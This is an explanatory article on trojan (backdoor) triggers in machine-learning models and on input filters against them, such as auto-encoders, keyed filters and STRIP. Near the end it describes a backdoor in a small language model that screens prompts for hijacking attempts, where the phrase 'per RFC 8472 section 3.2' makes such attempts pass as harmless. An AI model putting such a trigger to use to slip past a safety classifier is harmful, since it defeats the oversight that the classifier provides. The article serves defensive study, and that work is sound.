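# Input filtering and auto-encoder preprocessing against trojan triggers

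## What is a trojan trigger, and what can be done at the input?

A trojan, which many papers call a "backdoor", is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. The model works normally until an input contains the trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance, such as a sticker on a road sign or a particular pair of glasses on a face. An input filter defends against trojans without changing the model. It checks or changes every input before the model receives it, so that a trigger either doesn't reach the model or is too damaged to work.

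Trojans are a practical worry because many people use models they did not train. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) describes the designer of an access-control system who needs a face-recognition network and buys one from a vendor. A dishonest vendor can train the network to identify a spy as an employee with the right to enter. The designer has only clean inputs, meaning inputs without the trigger, to test the network on. These are photographs of the real staff, and the network passes the test because none of them sets off the hidden behaviour.

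### How a trojan gets into a model

Most attackers plant a trojan by poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this to a network that finds and classifies American traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs in training photographs, changed the labels from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained the network on these together with the ordinary photographs. Because only the square distinguishes the doctored stop signs from ordinary ones, a network trained to predict the labels learns to treat it as a cue that overrides the rest of the sign.

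The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square on them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the trojan. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office after sticking a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An attacker can plant a trojan by poisoning a tiny share of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000 were enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. Their attacker knew neither the design of the model nor the rest of the training data, so one insider on a data-collection team could do it. Other attackers have more control.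 A firm that trains models for hire can alter the training as it likes, and anyone who publishes a ready-made model can plant a trojan in it first. Adapting such a model to a new task does not reliably remove the trojan. When Gu and colleagues took a trojaned network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on Swedish ones, it correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those that carried the trigger.

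### Kinds of trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, gave a general formula for stamping a trigger onto an image. With p for the trigger's pattern, it reads:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the original image and x' is the triggered one. The pattern p is an image of the same size that holds the trigger's colours. The mask m sets how far the pattern replaces the original at each pixel, from 0 (the original is unchanged) to 1 (only the pattern shows). Values in between mix the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 200, the pattern has brightness 50 at that point and m is 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170.

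The simplest trigger is a patch, where the mask is 1 over a small area and 0 everywhere else. In one test on German traffic signs, Wang and colleagues used a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the corner of a 32 × 32 image. The trojaned model gave the attacker's label to 97.40% of signs with the square. Its accuracy on clean signs was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for a model without the trojan.

For an overlay, the mask has the same small value at every pixel, so a faint second picture covers the whole image. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as overlays. They also noticed that the trigger need not be equally strong in training and in use. In one experiment, they blended purple sunglasses into 57 training faces at a strength of 0.2, which a person looking through the data would have trouble noticing. They then attacked with the sunglasses at full strength and succeeded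 more than 90% of the time.

Some triggers do not fit the formula with any fixed mask and pattern. A warp bends the image slightly, moving existing pixels without adding new ones. Rotation is cruder. The attacker turns the poisoned images by a chosen angle, and an object seen at that angle becomes the trigger. Other attacks give each image its own trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which a second network generates a new pattern for each input, and training ensures that a pattern made for one image does not work on another, so a defender who recovers one pattern learns very little about the others.

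The triggers hardest to flag as suspicious are ordinary things. Chen and colleagues showed that a specific pair of commodity reading glasses can act as a trigger, while a different pair does not set the trojan off. Abbasi and colleagues list clothing colours, background objects and reflections in glass as other possibilities. An image with such a trigger contains no foreign pattern, so a filter would have to remove something that belongs in the picture. The access-control case is more extreme because the trigger is the whole input, the spy's face.

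### What the attacker knows and the defender does not

The attacker knows the trigger and the target, which is the output the trigger should produce. The defender knows neither, and usually does not know whether there is a trojan at all. In most research, however, the defender has a set of clean examples with correct labels. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on trojan defences, calls this a standard assumption in the field.

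Testing a network on clean examples does little to reveal a trojan, because the attacker takes care to preserve accuracy on clean inputs. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that trojaned networks had an error rate on clean digits at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a trojan, and sometimes slightly lower. They concluded that validation testing alone cannot detect the attack.

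Guessing at triggers does not get far either. Suppose the defender somehow knew that the trigger was a 4 × 4 patch of pure black and white pixels on a 32 × 32 image. There are 65,536 such patches and 841 places to put each one, so about 55 million candidates, before allowing for colours, other sizes, overlays or warps. (Trigger inversion, which uses the model itself to guide the search, is far quicker than guessing, but it brings assumptions of its own.)

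Some defenders have access to even less. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for models that locate objects in images, assumes the defender has no training data, no sample of the trigger and no view inside the model, and can only send in inputs and look at the outputs.

### Where a defender can step in

A defender can act at four points. Before training, they can search the dataset for poisoned examples and remove them. During training, they can change the procedure so that the model does not learn the link between trigger and target. After training, they can repair the model by retraining it on clean data or removing the neurons that respond to the trigger. Once the model is in use, they can act on its input.

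Of the defences Abad and colleagues counted, nearly 60% act after training and 33% during it, while few clean the data beforehand. They sorted the defences only by training stage, so the "after training" group includes both filters on a deployed model's inputs and repairs to the model.

The choice of defense usually depends on access. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, point out that cleaning the data requires having it and that changing the training requires control of it. The buyer of a finished model has neither. Repairing the model, where possible, is the serious alternative to filtering. Liu and colleagues retrained their trojaned network on clean data, and the share of triggers that still worked fell from over 99% to under 6%, while accuracy on legitimate inputs fell only from 98% to 96%. But repair requires the defender to be able to read and change the weights,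 the numbers inside the network that are set by training.

That fails in two common situations. The model's weights may be fixed, as in a network built into a chip, or the model may sit on the vendor's servers, where the customer sends in a picture and gets back a label. A customer in either position who suspects a trojan can stop using the model or filter its inputs. Stopping is not always realistic because, as Wang and colleagues note, the task may be so unusual that no other supplier covers it, and the customer may lack the data to train a replacement.

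The filter leaves the trojan in the model, so a trigger that gets past the filter works as well as before.

### Rejecting and purifying

Some filters block any input that looks triggered from reaching the model. Liu and colleagues built one that caught 99.8% of triggered inputs, but its false alarm rate, the share of clean inputs that a filter flags as triggered, was 12.2%.

Other filters purify the input, changing it to remove any trigger while keeping the content, and then pass it on. The same 2017 paper also tested this approach with an auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a smaller internal representation. A purifier does not need to detect whether an input has a trigger, since it can treat every input alike. However, this means it also alters clean inputs, which make up nearly all of the inputs it receives.

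The choice between rejecting a suspicious input and cleaning it depends on the consequences of withholding it from the model. An automated door can stay shut until a guard arrives, but a self-driving car has to read stop signs, so a filter that rejects a sign because of a sticker achieves much of what the attacker wanted. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *SemPurify* that detection leaves the trigger in place, so the flagged input remains unusable even when somebody needs it.

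The two can be combined. *SpeechGuard* (2026), a defence for speech recognition, first flags suspicious recordings and then purifies only those, so a clean recording flagged by mistake is not discarded, though it may be recognised less accurately. *SpeechGuard* measured this effect by purifying 1,000 clean recordings as if the first stage had flagged them all. Accuracy dropped by no more than 10%, except where the trigger was random noise.

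### Three measures, and why two are not enough

Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly with the filter in place. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that still produce the attacker's chosen output. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that get their true label after filtering.

Suppose a defender tests a filter on 100 clean stop signs and 100 stop signs with a sticker meant to make the model read them as speed-limit signs. With the filter running, the model reads 94 of the clean signs correctly. Of the signs with stickers, it reads 3 as speed-limit signs, 42 as stop signs and 55 as warning signs. Clean accuracy is 94%, attack success is 3% and recovered accuracy is 42%. The model still mislabels 58 of the 100 signs with stickers, but someone who saw only the first two numbers would think that the filter worked.

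Yu and colleagues tested several input filters on images of German traffic signs, using a small patch as the trigger. Two of the filters, DataElixir and ZIP, use image generators to reconstruct each input image.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.31% | 100.00% | 5.70% |
| DataElixir | 94.38% | 2.49% | 41.73% |
| ZIP | 89.85% | 3.63% | 88.34% |

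DataElixir comes out ahead on clean accuracy and on attack success. But ZIP gives the right answer on a triggered sign more than twice as often. DataElixir had broken the link to the attacker's label in nearly every case and in most cases put some third label in its place. Its clean accuracy gives no warning of this, because it repaints only the inputs that it flags and passes the others through untouched. Some caution is in order about the exact figures: they come from the makers of a competing filter, who ran DataElixir only on test inputs, although it can also work on the training data. (The 5.70% in the first row is not a sign of partial recovery. Some of the test signs belong to the attacker's target class anyway, so for them the attacker's label happens to be the true one.)

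How much a third label matters depends on what the attacker wants. Gu and colleagues also built a network whose trigger leads to a random wrong label instead of a fixed target, and it classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. For such an attacker, every misread sign is a success, so a filter with 41.73% recovered accuracy would still let the attack succeed on most triggered signs.

Recovered accuracy assumes that a triggered input has a true label to recover, as a stop sign with a sticker on it does. If the network has labels only for staff, the spy's face has no true label, and the best a filter can do is keep the spy from being let in.

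## How does an auto-encoder disarm a trigger?

In 2017, Liu and colleagues tested an auto-encoder that researchers still use as a baseline. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the bottleneck, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list alone.

Each handwritten digit in the experiment has 784 pixels. If the bottleneck holds only 50 numbers, for example, the encoder cannot pass on every pixel separately. It can still pass on most of the image, because the pixels of real digits depend heavily on one another. The corners are nearly always black and strokes rarely break off, so a few numbers for the slant, thickness and curve of the strokes determine most of the image.

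### Training on clean images only

The defender trains the auto-encoder by feeding it clean images and adjusting its weights so that each output comes closer to its input. Training reduces the squared error:

E = (1 / 2n) · Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Here n is the number of training images, xᵢ is one of those images and f(xᵢ) is its reconstruction. The squared term in bars is the sum of the squared differences at every pixel. One pixel off by 10 adds as much to the error as 100 pixels each off by 1, so large pixel errors influence training the most.

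The formula contains no labels and makes no reference to the classifier. This was the attraction for Liu and colleagues, since the buyer of a network may have no labelled examples. (Labelling images may be the very job for which they bought it.)

A trained auto-encoder reproduces a clean image almost unchanged but alters an image that contains a trigger. The bottleneck has room only for the features that vary among clean images, and encoding a trigger would not have lowered the training error, since no training image had one. The decoder was trained to produce only clean images. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes how the auto-encoder reconstructs even an unfamiliar input according to its training data. The output can differ considerably from the original, so the classifier may no longer find the pattern that activates the trojan.

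### A filter for two numbers

Suppose that images have only two pixels, x1 and x2, and that these are always equal in clean images, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) or (5, 5). On a graph, the clean images all lie on the line x1 = x2, so one number is enough to locate each one. The encoder averages the two pixels, and the decoder writes that average into both places. This moves every input to the nearest point on the line, an operation called projection.

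Now take the clean image (2, 2) and add three different triggers to it.

| Trigger | Triggered input | After the filter | What is left of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | nothing |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | all of it |
| (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |

The trigger (1, −1) is perpendicular to the line of clean images, so the filter removes it completely. Adding the trigger (1, 1) produces an ordinary clean image, which the filter does not change. The trigger (2, 0) is the sum of the other two, so the filter removes the (1, −1) part and keeps the (1, 1) part.

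Whether the remaining part of the trigger still sets off the trojan depends on the classifier. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a network whose trigger was a small square of black and grey pixels. Darkening the grey pixels made the attack fail much more often, but brightening them made no difference.

The filter removes whatever clean data never contain, whether or not it is a trigger. Suppose an image with no trigger arrives as (2.4, 1.6) because of dust on the lens. The filter changes it to (2, 2), just as it would if an attacker had caused the difference. Here the change helps, but it would hurt if the difference had carried information that the classifier needed. A denoising auto-encoder, which learns to recover original images from copies with added random noise, may have the same problem. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*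 (2023) tested one and concluded that it may remove helpful information along with the trigger.

The size of the change does not reliably reveal a trigger either. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) suggests measuring the distance between an input and its reconstruction, and refusing the input if the distance is too large. In the two-pixel example, the trigger that survives intact has an error of zero, and (3, 1) and (4, 2) both have a squared error of 2 even though the filter disarms one completely and the other only partly.

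An encoder that ignored the second pixel and copied the first into both positions would also reproduce every clean image perfectly, yet it would turn (3, 1) into (3, 3). Averaging has the lower reconstruction error only if clean pixels differ slightly at random, as they do in real photographs. Clean data alone may not determine how an auto-encoder handles other inputs, so two filters that look equally good on clean images can treat the same trigger differently.

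### How narrow should the bottleneck be?

The auto-encoder in the example could copy any input exactly, including the trigger, if its bottleneck held two numbers. It would produce the same output for every image if the bottleneck held none. A useful filter needs a bottleneck between these extremes, and the defender has to choose its size without a trigger to test on.

In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022) measured the effect with four filters of increasing complexity. All four were variational auto-encoders, which add randomness at the bottleneck, and the test images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The simplest filter held attack success to between 4% and 15%, depending on the trigger, but lowered clean accuracy by 33 to 41 points. The most complex filter had skip connections,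 which carry detail from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the bottleneck. It lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points, but at least 98.8% of the triggers still worked.

The second most complex filter had the highest recovered accuracy. It lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 8 points and left attack success at 1% to 11%. The filter with the highest clean accuracy did nothing against the attack, so clean accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a filter.

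### Handwritten digits and printed 4s

Liu and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their trigger was the digit 4 printed in a computer font. As with the spy's face, the whole image was the trigger.

The experiment used ten trojaned networks trained on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed 4s. Each network learned to label a printed 4 as a different digit, from "0" to "9". Before filtering, the trojaned networks gave the attacker's label to an average of 99.2% of the printed 4s in the test set. They classified 97.77% of the handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97.97% for a network trained without a trojan.

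Liu and colleagues trained the auto-encoder, which had three hidden layers, only on the 60,000 handwritten digits. They then ran 10,000 other handwritten digits and 1,016 printed 4s through it. The handwritten digits changed little, but the printed 4s came out so badly distorted that a person could not tell what digit some of them were meant to be.

The filter cut the share of printed 4s that received the attacker's label from 99.2% to 9.8%. It also lowered the trojaned networks' accuracy on handwritten digits by 2.36 points, to 95.41%. The trojan-free network lost only 1.00 point, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In 96.8% of cases, the trojaned networks gave a printed 4 the same label as the trojan-free network did.

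In the same paper, Liu and colleagues tested two detectors that reject inputs. The defender has no triggers to train on, so they trained ten yes-or-no classifiers, one for each digit. The classifier for 0, for example, labels 0s "yes" and everything else "no". At least one classifier should label a real handwritten digit "yes". If all ten label an input "no", the detector rejects it.

One detector used support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary, and another used decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of simple rules.

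| Detector | Triggers caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines | 72.6% | 13.4% |
| Decision trees | 99.8% | 12.2% |

The decision trees falsely flagged about 1,220 of the 10,000 handwritten digits, while the auto-encoder caused about 236 extra misreadings among as many digits. These errors are hard to compare directly because only the misread digits go through unnoticed. Unlike the auto-encoder, the detectors also need labelled training data.

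### What the 9.8% means

The attack success rate was 9.8%, but the design of the experiment suggests that a smaller share of triggers got past the filter.

Ten identical copies of the trojan-free network, each assigned a different target label from 0 to 9, would all give the same label to a distorted 4, perhaps "7". This would count as a successful attack only for the copy whose target is 7. Whatever label the copies give, it matches the target of exactly one of them, so networks with no trojan would average a 10% attack success rate.

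Liu and colleagues report that the filter disabled 90.2% of triggers. The remaining 9.8% is about the rate that chance would produce, so even a perfect filter would have scored about 90% on this measure.

Based on the agreement figure, at most about 1.5% of the printed 4s got the attacker's label from the trojaned networks but a different label from the trojan-free one. The networks disagreed on 3.2% of the printed 4s. If the trojans had caused all of these disagreements, attack success would have risen to about 13%. It was 9.8%, so changes away from the attacker's label slightly outnumbered changes towards it, and the changes towards it were less than half of the 3.2%.

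A trojaned network and a trojan-free one may output the same wrong digit, so these results don't show that the networks classify the printed 4s correctly. Liu and colleagues did not report recovered accuracy.

The test was also easy. It used a single type of trigger, taken from a completely different set of images than the clean data. The digits are simple enough for a small auto-encoder to reproduce well. Because the whole image was the trigger, the filter never had to remove a patch and keep the picture around it. And the attacker had not tried to choose a trigger that would survive the filter.

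### Colour photographs

Li and colleagues tried an auto-encoder on CIFAR-10 photographs, with two standard image classifiers and three attacks. In each attack, the trojan made the classifier label the image "deer". One trigger was a 3 × 3 black-and-white square, and another was the same square blended in at a strength of 0.2. In the last attack, the poisoned training images were all real pictures of deer, so there were no wrong labels to notice.

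Without a filter, the triggers worked 95.6% to 100% of the time. With the auto-encoder, they worked 1.7% to 2.7% of the time, which is again close to chance. The filtered classifiers mislabelled 12% to 15% of clean images, so if those mistakes fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, the classifiers would label around 1.5% of images "deer" even without a trojan.

The filter cost between 4.7 and 6.6 points of clean accuracy, about two to three times what it had cost on handwritten digits. For one classifier, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.5%, which means that the number of mistakes on clean images more than doubled. Photographs contain far more detail than digits, and a bottleneck that loses the trigger loses some of that as well. (Shrinking each image slightly worked about as well at a lower cost, as long as the attacker had not prepared for it.)

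An auto-encoder disarms a trigger by damaging the image selectively, mostly altering what clean images lack. Li and colleagues' results with random noise suggest that damaging the image is not enough on its own. When they added strong noise to every image, accuracy on clean images fell to 36.4%, but the black-and-white square trigger still worked 100% of the time. The noise left the square recognisable while hiding much of the rest of the image.

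The filter did somewhat worse when Li and colleagues used a universal perturbation as the trigger. A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern, computed in advance to mislead a classifier when added to almost any image. Despite the filter, this trigger still worked 4.5% of the time on one classifier and 11.6% on the other.

Another test on CIFAR-10 went much worse. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks* used a second network to generate patches that varied in pattern and position. On handwritten digits, an auto-encoder stopped the attack and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.8% and the attack's success by only 25%, from nearly 100%. A likely explanation is that a classifier trained on many versions of a trigger also responds to a distorted one, whereas a classifier trained on one fixed square responds only to something close to that square. The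 auto-encoders also differed, so the trigger may not explain the whole gap.

### Where the 2017 filter fails

Do and colleagues tested the method of Liu and colleagues more broadly. They used it to train an auto-encoder on each of four datasets, then tried five kinds of trigger. The attack success rate was above 98% in every case before filtering. The table shows the rate after filtering.

| Trigger | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Celebrity faces |
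|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 1.29% | 2.74% | 0.00% | 9.98% |
| Noise overlays | 3.69% | 0.78% | 0.00% | 25.57% |
| Picture overlays | 1.81% | 35.85% | 52.61% | 73.63% |
| A new pattern for each image | 1.14% | 20.48% | 2.06% | 15.09% |
| Warps | 1.66% | 34.85% | 62.33% | 76.49% |

On handwritten digits, the filter stopped every trigger. On the other datasets, it mostly stopped patches and noise but let through many of the picture overlays and warps. These attack success rates come from the developers of rival filters, and the rates for faces are somewhat too high because the classifier was only 79% accurate to begin with and some of its ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks. Neither point explains why, on the same traffic signs, attacks succeeded 0% of the time with a noise overlay and 52.61% of the time with a picture overlay.

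The two-pixel example offers an explanation. Random noise does not resemble anything in a photograph, so it points away from the clean data, as (1, −1) does. The picture overlays were faint photographs of things like sweets and crayons, made up of edges, colours and textures that an auto-encoder for photographs must be able to reproduce. A warped traffic sign still looks like a traffic sign. Both of these triggers therefore lie largely along the clean data, as (1, 1) does. The same overlays fail on handwritten digits because a photograph of sweets looks nothing like a pen stroke.

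The filter works less well when the clean data are more varied, because an auto-encoder that has to reproduce more kinds of image can also reproduce more kinds of trigger.

### Triggers that occur in clean data

Liu and colleagues argued that a trigger should look unlike clean data, because a trigger from the same distribution as the ordinary inputs would turn up when the buyer tested the network, and the resulting errors would reveal the trojan.

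The argument is sound for common features but weaker for rare ones. If a trigger appears in one clean image in a thousand, it will cause very few errors in testing. Liu and colleagues point out that users tolerate occasional mistakes from a neural network, so an error is not proof of anything malicious.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) built an attack of this kind in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*. For face recognition, their trigger was a particular hairstyle, which they added to the training photographs with image-editing software. Different faces need different changes to acquire the same hairstyle, so there is no fixed pattern to find. The changes can also be large without looking suspicious, because hair is a normal part of a photograph of a person. For general photographs from the ImageNet dataset, the trigger was a visual style.

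The auto-encoder did little against either attack. On faces, attack success fell from 80.60% to 68.55%, and clean accuracy from 77.15% to 73.85%. On ImageNet, attack success fell from 59.28% to 47.20%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 82.46% to 64.74%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that their triggers are not small patterns added on top of an image. They used one auto-encoder, trained on ImageNet, for both tests. One trained only on faces might have behaved differently, though it would still have had to reproduce hairstyles.

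### The filter's own training data

An auto-encoder is a neural network, so an attacker can plant a trojan in it too. *BAAAN* (2020) describes auto-encoders that reproduce clean images faithfully but output an image the attacker chose whenever the input has a coloured square in its top-left corner. A defender who downloads a ready-made filter runs the same risk of getting a trojan as the buyer of the classifier, and can avoid it by training the filter on data they trust.

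The training data must also be free of the trigger. In the two-pixel example, if the training set included many images like (3, 1), the auto-encoder would have to learn to reproduce them and would no longer remove the trigger (1, −1). A buyer who gets the classifier and the sample images from the same vendor cannot rule this out.

*SpeechGuard*, from 2026, deliberately trains its auto-encoder on triggered inputs. The defender pairs 100 recordings flagged by the first stage with clean ones. The auto-encoder learns from these pairs which frequencies to suppress at each moment. This lowered attack success by more than 90% in every test. The filter no longer has to treat everything unusual as a trigger, but the defender must already have caught some triggers.

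## Why does a filter keyed to known triggers miss an unknown one?

The auto-encoder in *SpeechGuard* learns from triggers that the defender has already caught, so it is a keyed filter. The key can be a particular trigger, a family of triggers or a property that known triggers share. A keyed filter can work very well on inputs that fit its key, but the attacker chooses the trigger and has no reason to choose one that fits.

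### The argument from the unknown trigger

The count of 4 × 4 patches showed that the defender cannot realistically guess the trigger, and patches are only one kind of trigger. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes triggers as different as stripes across the whole picture and a special lens fitted to the camera.

An attacker who supplies a trojaned model is very unlikely to include the poisoned images, as Gao, Xu and colleagues note in *STRIP* (2019). Without images that contain the real trigger, the defender cannot train the filter on it or measure how often the filter misses it. The defender can still get a good estimate of the false alarm rate from a few thousand clean images.

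Testing the filter on triggers the defender invents does not show how often it would miss an attacker's trigger, because the attacker does not draw from the defender's pool. If the attacker's trigger were a random draw from that pool, catching 100 out of 100 test triggers would let the defender be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than 3% of such triggers.

A filter keyed to known triggers may still catch an unknown one if it happens to match what the filter checks for, but the defender has no grounds for counting on that.

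### Counting a small case

A smaller black-and-white patch, 3 × 3 pixels on a 32 × 32 image, can have 30 × 30 = 900 positions and 2⁹ = 512 patterns, which makes 460,800 possible triggers. A filter that recognises only one of them covers about 0.0002% of the total.

These numbers make a single key look worse than it is, because a trojan usually responds to more than one exact trigger. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, pasted 3 × 3 patches at random positions in CIFAR-10 photographs. A model trained this way responds to the patch wherever it appears. A filter that searches the whole image for the pattern covers all 900 positions at once, which leaves only the 512 patterns to tell apart. (Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white patterns, which is how many remain when rotations, mirror images and colour swaps of a pattern count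 as one.)

Variations of the pattern can also activate the trojan. Qiao and colleagues trained a trojan into a model with a single patch, then repeatedly searched the model for patches that activated the trojan, starting from a different random point each time. They found a continuous range of patches, many of which worked better than the original.

A filter can also match patterns that differ slightly from its key. Allowing one wrong pixel covers 10 of the 512 black-and-white patterns, and allowing up to two covers 46. This only helps if the key is already close to the attacker's trigger.

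### How far does a trojan stretch?

A trojan does not respond to every variation of its trigger, as Li and colleagues found when they darkened their trigger's grey pixels. It is hard to predict from the trigger alone which variations will activate the trojan.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows this with text. Lelle planted a trojan in a small language model that labelled prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another model. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like an ordinary citation of an internet standard. When a hijacking attempt began with this phrase, the model labelled it as harmless.

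Other RFC citations set off the trojan 96% of the time. Citations of other bodies' documents, such as ISO standards, did so only 17% of the time, even when they had the same section structure. The model had apparently learned to respond to "RFC" and not to citations in general. When Lelle repeated the attack on a different language model, the trojan responded to the word "per" instead. Phrases that began with "per" set it off 90% of the time, and other phrases 5%. A defender who knew the original trigger would still have to guess which of its words mattered.

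A trojaned model can respond to triggers that look nothing like the original. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, used trojaned image classifiers to compute alternative triggers. These still succeeded more than 90% of the time after repairs to the model had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. A filter keyed to the original trigger would also miss these alternatives, although the repairs themselves were not input filters.

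An attacker can plan for a filter keyed to known triggers. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that poisons the training data with one trigger and then uses a family of others on the finished model. Even a defender who finds the poisoned images then learns a trigger that the attacker never intends to use.

### An exact pattern

The narrowest filter stores a copy of one trigger. It slides the copy across the image, compares the pixels at every position, and rejects or blanks out anything that matches. If the pattern is unusual, few clean images will contain it, so false alarms are rare.

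A detector trained on examples can also learn to recognise too narrow a range of triggers. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a detector they had built for other triggers on images with a blurred pattern. It then recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but could not detect other blurred patterns.

Adding patterns to a filter's list helps only against triggers that repeat. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy built a filter that stores past triggers. Attacks still succeeded 16.34% of the time when the trigger changed with every image, compared with 2% to 5% for most other triggers.

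### A family learned from examples

A defender who knows several triggers can train an auto-encoder to remove them. The auto-encoder of 2017 learned to reproduce its own input. This one receives an image with a trigger and learns to output the same image without it, so training reduces a different error:

E = (1 / 2n) · Σ ‖f(x'ᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is a clean image, x'ᵢ is the same image with a known trigger added, and f(x'ᵢ) is the auto-encoder's output. Ideally, the auto-encoder learns what the known triggers have in common and can remove new ones of the same kind.

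In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the two pixels of a clean image are always equal. Suppose that every known trigger changes only the first pixel. The auto-encoder can then restore every training image perfectly by ignoring the first pixel and copying the second into both places. The table compares this filter with the earlier one, which averages the two pixels. The clean image is (2, 2) in both rows.

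| Trigger | Triggered input | After averaging | After training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), known | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 2), unknown | (2, 4) | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

The filter trained on pairs removes the known trigger completely, while averaging leaves part of it. With the unknown trigger, the filter copies the altered pixel over the intact one, and the result is further from the clean image than what averaging produces. A test on clean images would not show the difference.

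*Defending Deep Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attack by Using De-Trigger Autoencoder* (Kwon, 2025) uses an auto-encoder to remove the trigger and treats an input as triggered if the classifier's label then changes. The method caught 91.5% of triggered inputs on handwritten digits, 82.3% on small pictures of clothing and 90.9% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean inputs was 96.1%, 89.6% and 91.2%, respectively.

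The method depends on the auto-encoder damaging the trigger. If an unfamiliar trigger passes through it intact, the label stays the same and the filter treats the input as clean. Kwon's figures are single rates for whole datasets, so they do not show how well the filter would work on a different family of triggers.

Zeng and colleagues tested a detector on triggers that differed from those used in training. The training triggers were all imitations, which they made by altering clean images in five ways: adding a white block, a coloured block, random noise, a shadow or a faint second picture. The test triggers came from published attacks.

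A detector trained on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs caught only 30.90% of images with a Hello Kitty overlay and 1.38% of those with a small white square. Its accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 2% of clean images, so it did no better than chance on white squares, even though its training data included white blocks.

### Predictions that stay too stable

A filter can also be keyed to how a trigger acts, whatever it looks like. Attackers usually want a trigger that works on any image. Gao and colleagues realised that this makes the trigger detectable, because it should keep working even when the defender badly disturbs the rest of the image.

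The STRIP filter makes 100 copies of each input, blends each copy with a different clean image, and runs all the blends through the model. If the input is a clean 8, the model's answer depends on which digit STRIP mixed in. If the 8 has a trigger on it, the model gives the attacker's label almost every time.

STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads the probability out. For one blend, the entropy is:

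H = −Σ yᵢ · log₂ yᵢ

yᵢ is the probability the model gives class i. H is 0 if one digit gets all the probability, 1 if two digits get half each, and about 3.32 if all ten digits get equal shares. STRIP averages H over the 100 blends and flags the input if the average is too low.

(The formula does not compare the answers for different blends. If the model gave a different answer for every blend but put all its probability on that answer each time, the average would still be 0. The method therefore relies on blends of clean images spreading the model's probability over several classes.)

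The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. In a test on handwritten digits, clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.196 with a standard deviation of 0.074. Gao and colleagues assumed a normal distribution and set the threshold at 0.026, about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, so that the filter would flag 1% of clean digits. The filter missed 1.85% of digits with a nine-pixel square. It missed none in four other tests on digits, photographs and traffic signs with the same false alarm rate.

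STRIP also perfectly separated clean images from images with a Hello Kitty overlay that covered the whole picture. This is an advantage over filters keyed to a trigger's appearance, since a nine-pixel square and a full-size cartoon share almost no features that such a filter could look for.

The filter is still keyed only to triggers that work on any image. Gao and colleagues built a trojan whose trigger depends on what else is in the picture. It made a classifier label seven kinds of CIFAR-10 image as "horse" 98.20% of the time, but it worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending in another image can therefore stop the trigger from working.

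Clean and triggered inputs still had visibly different entropies in this test. Gao and colleagues thought a defender with some triggered samples could probably tell the two apart, but concluded that STRIP appears ineffective without such samples.

Do and colleagues tested STRIP on the same five kinds of trigger they had tried on the 2017 auto-encoder. It worked well on patches and both kinds of overlay. But with the false alarm rate set at 10%, it missed more than 90% of warps and of patterns generated separately for each image, which is no better than flagging one input in ten at random.

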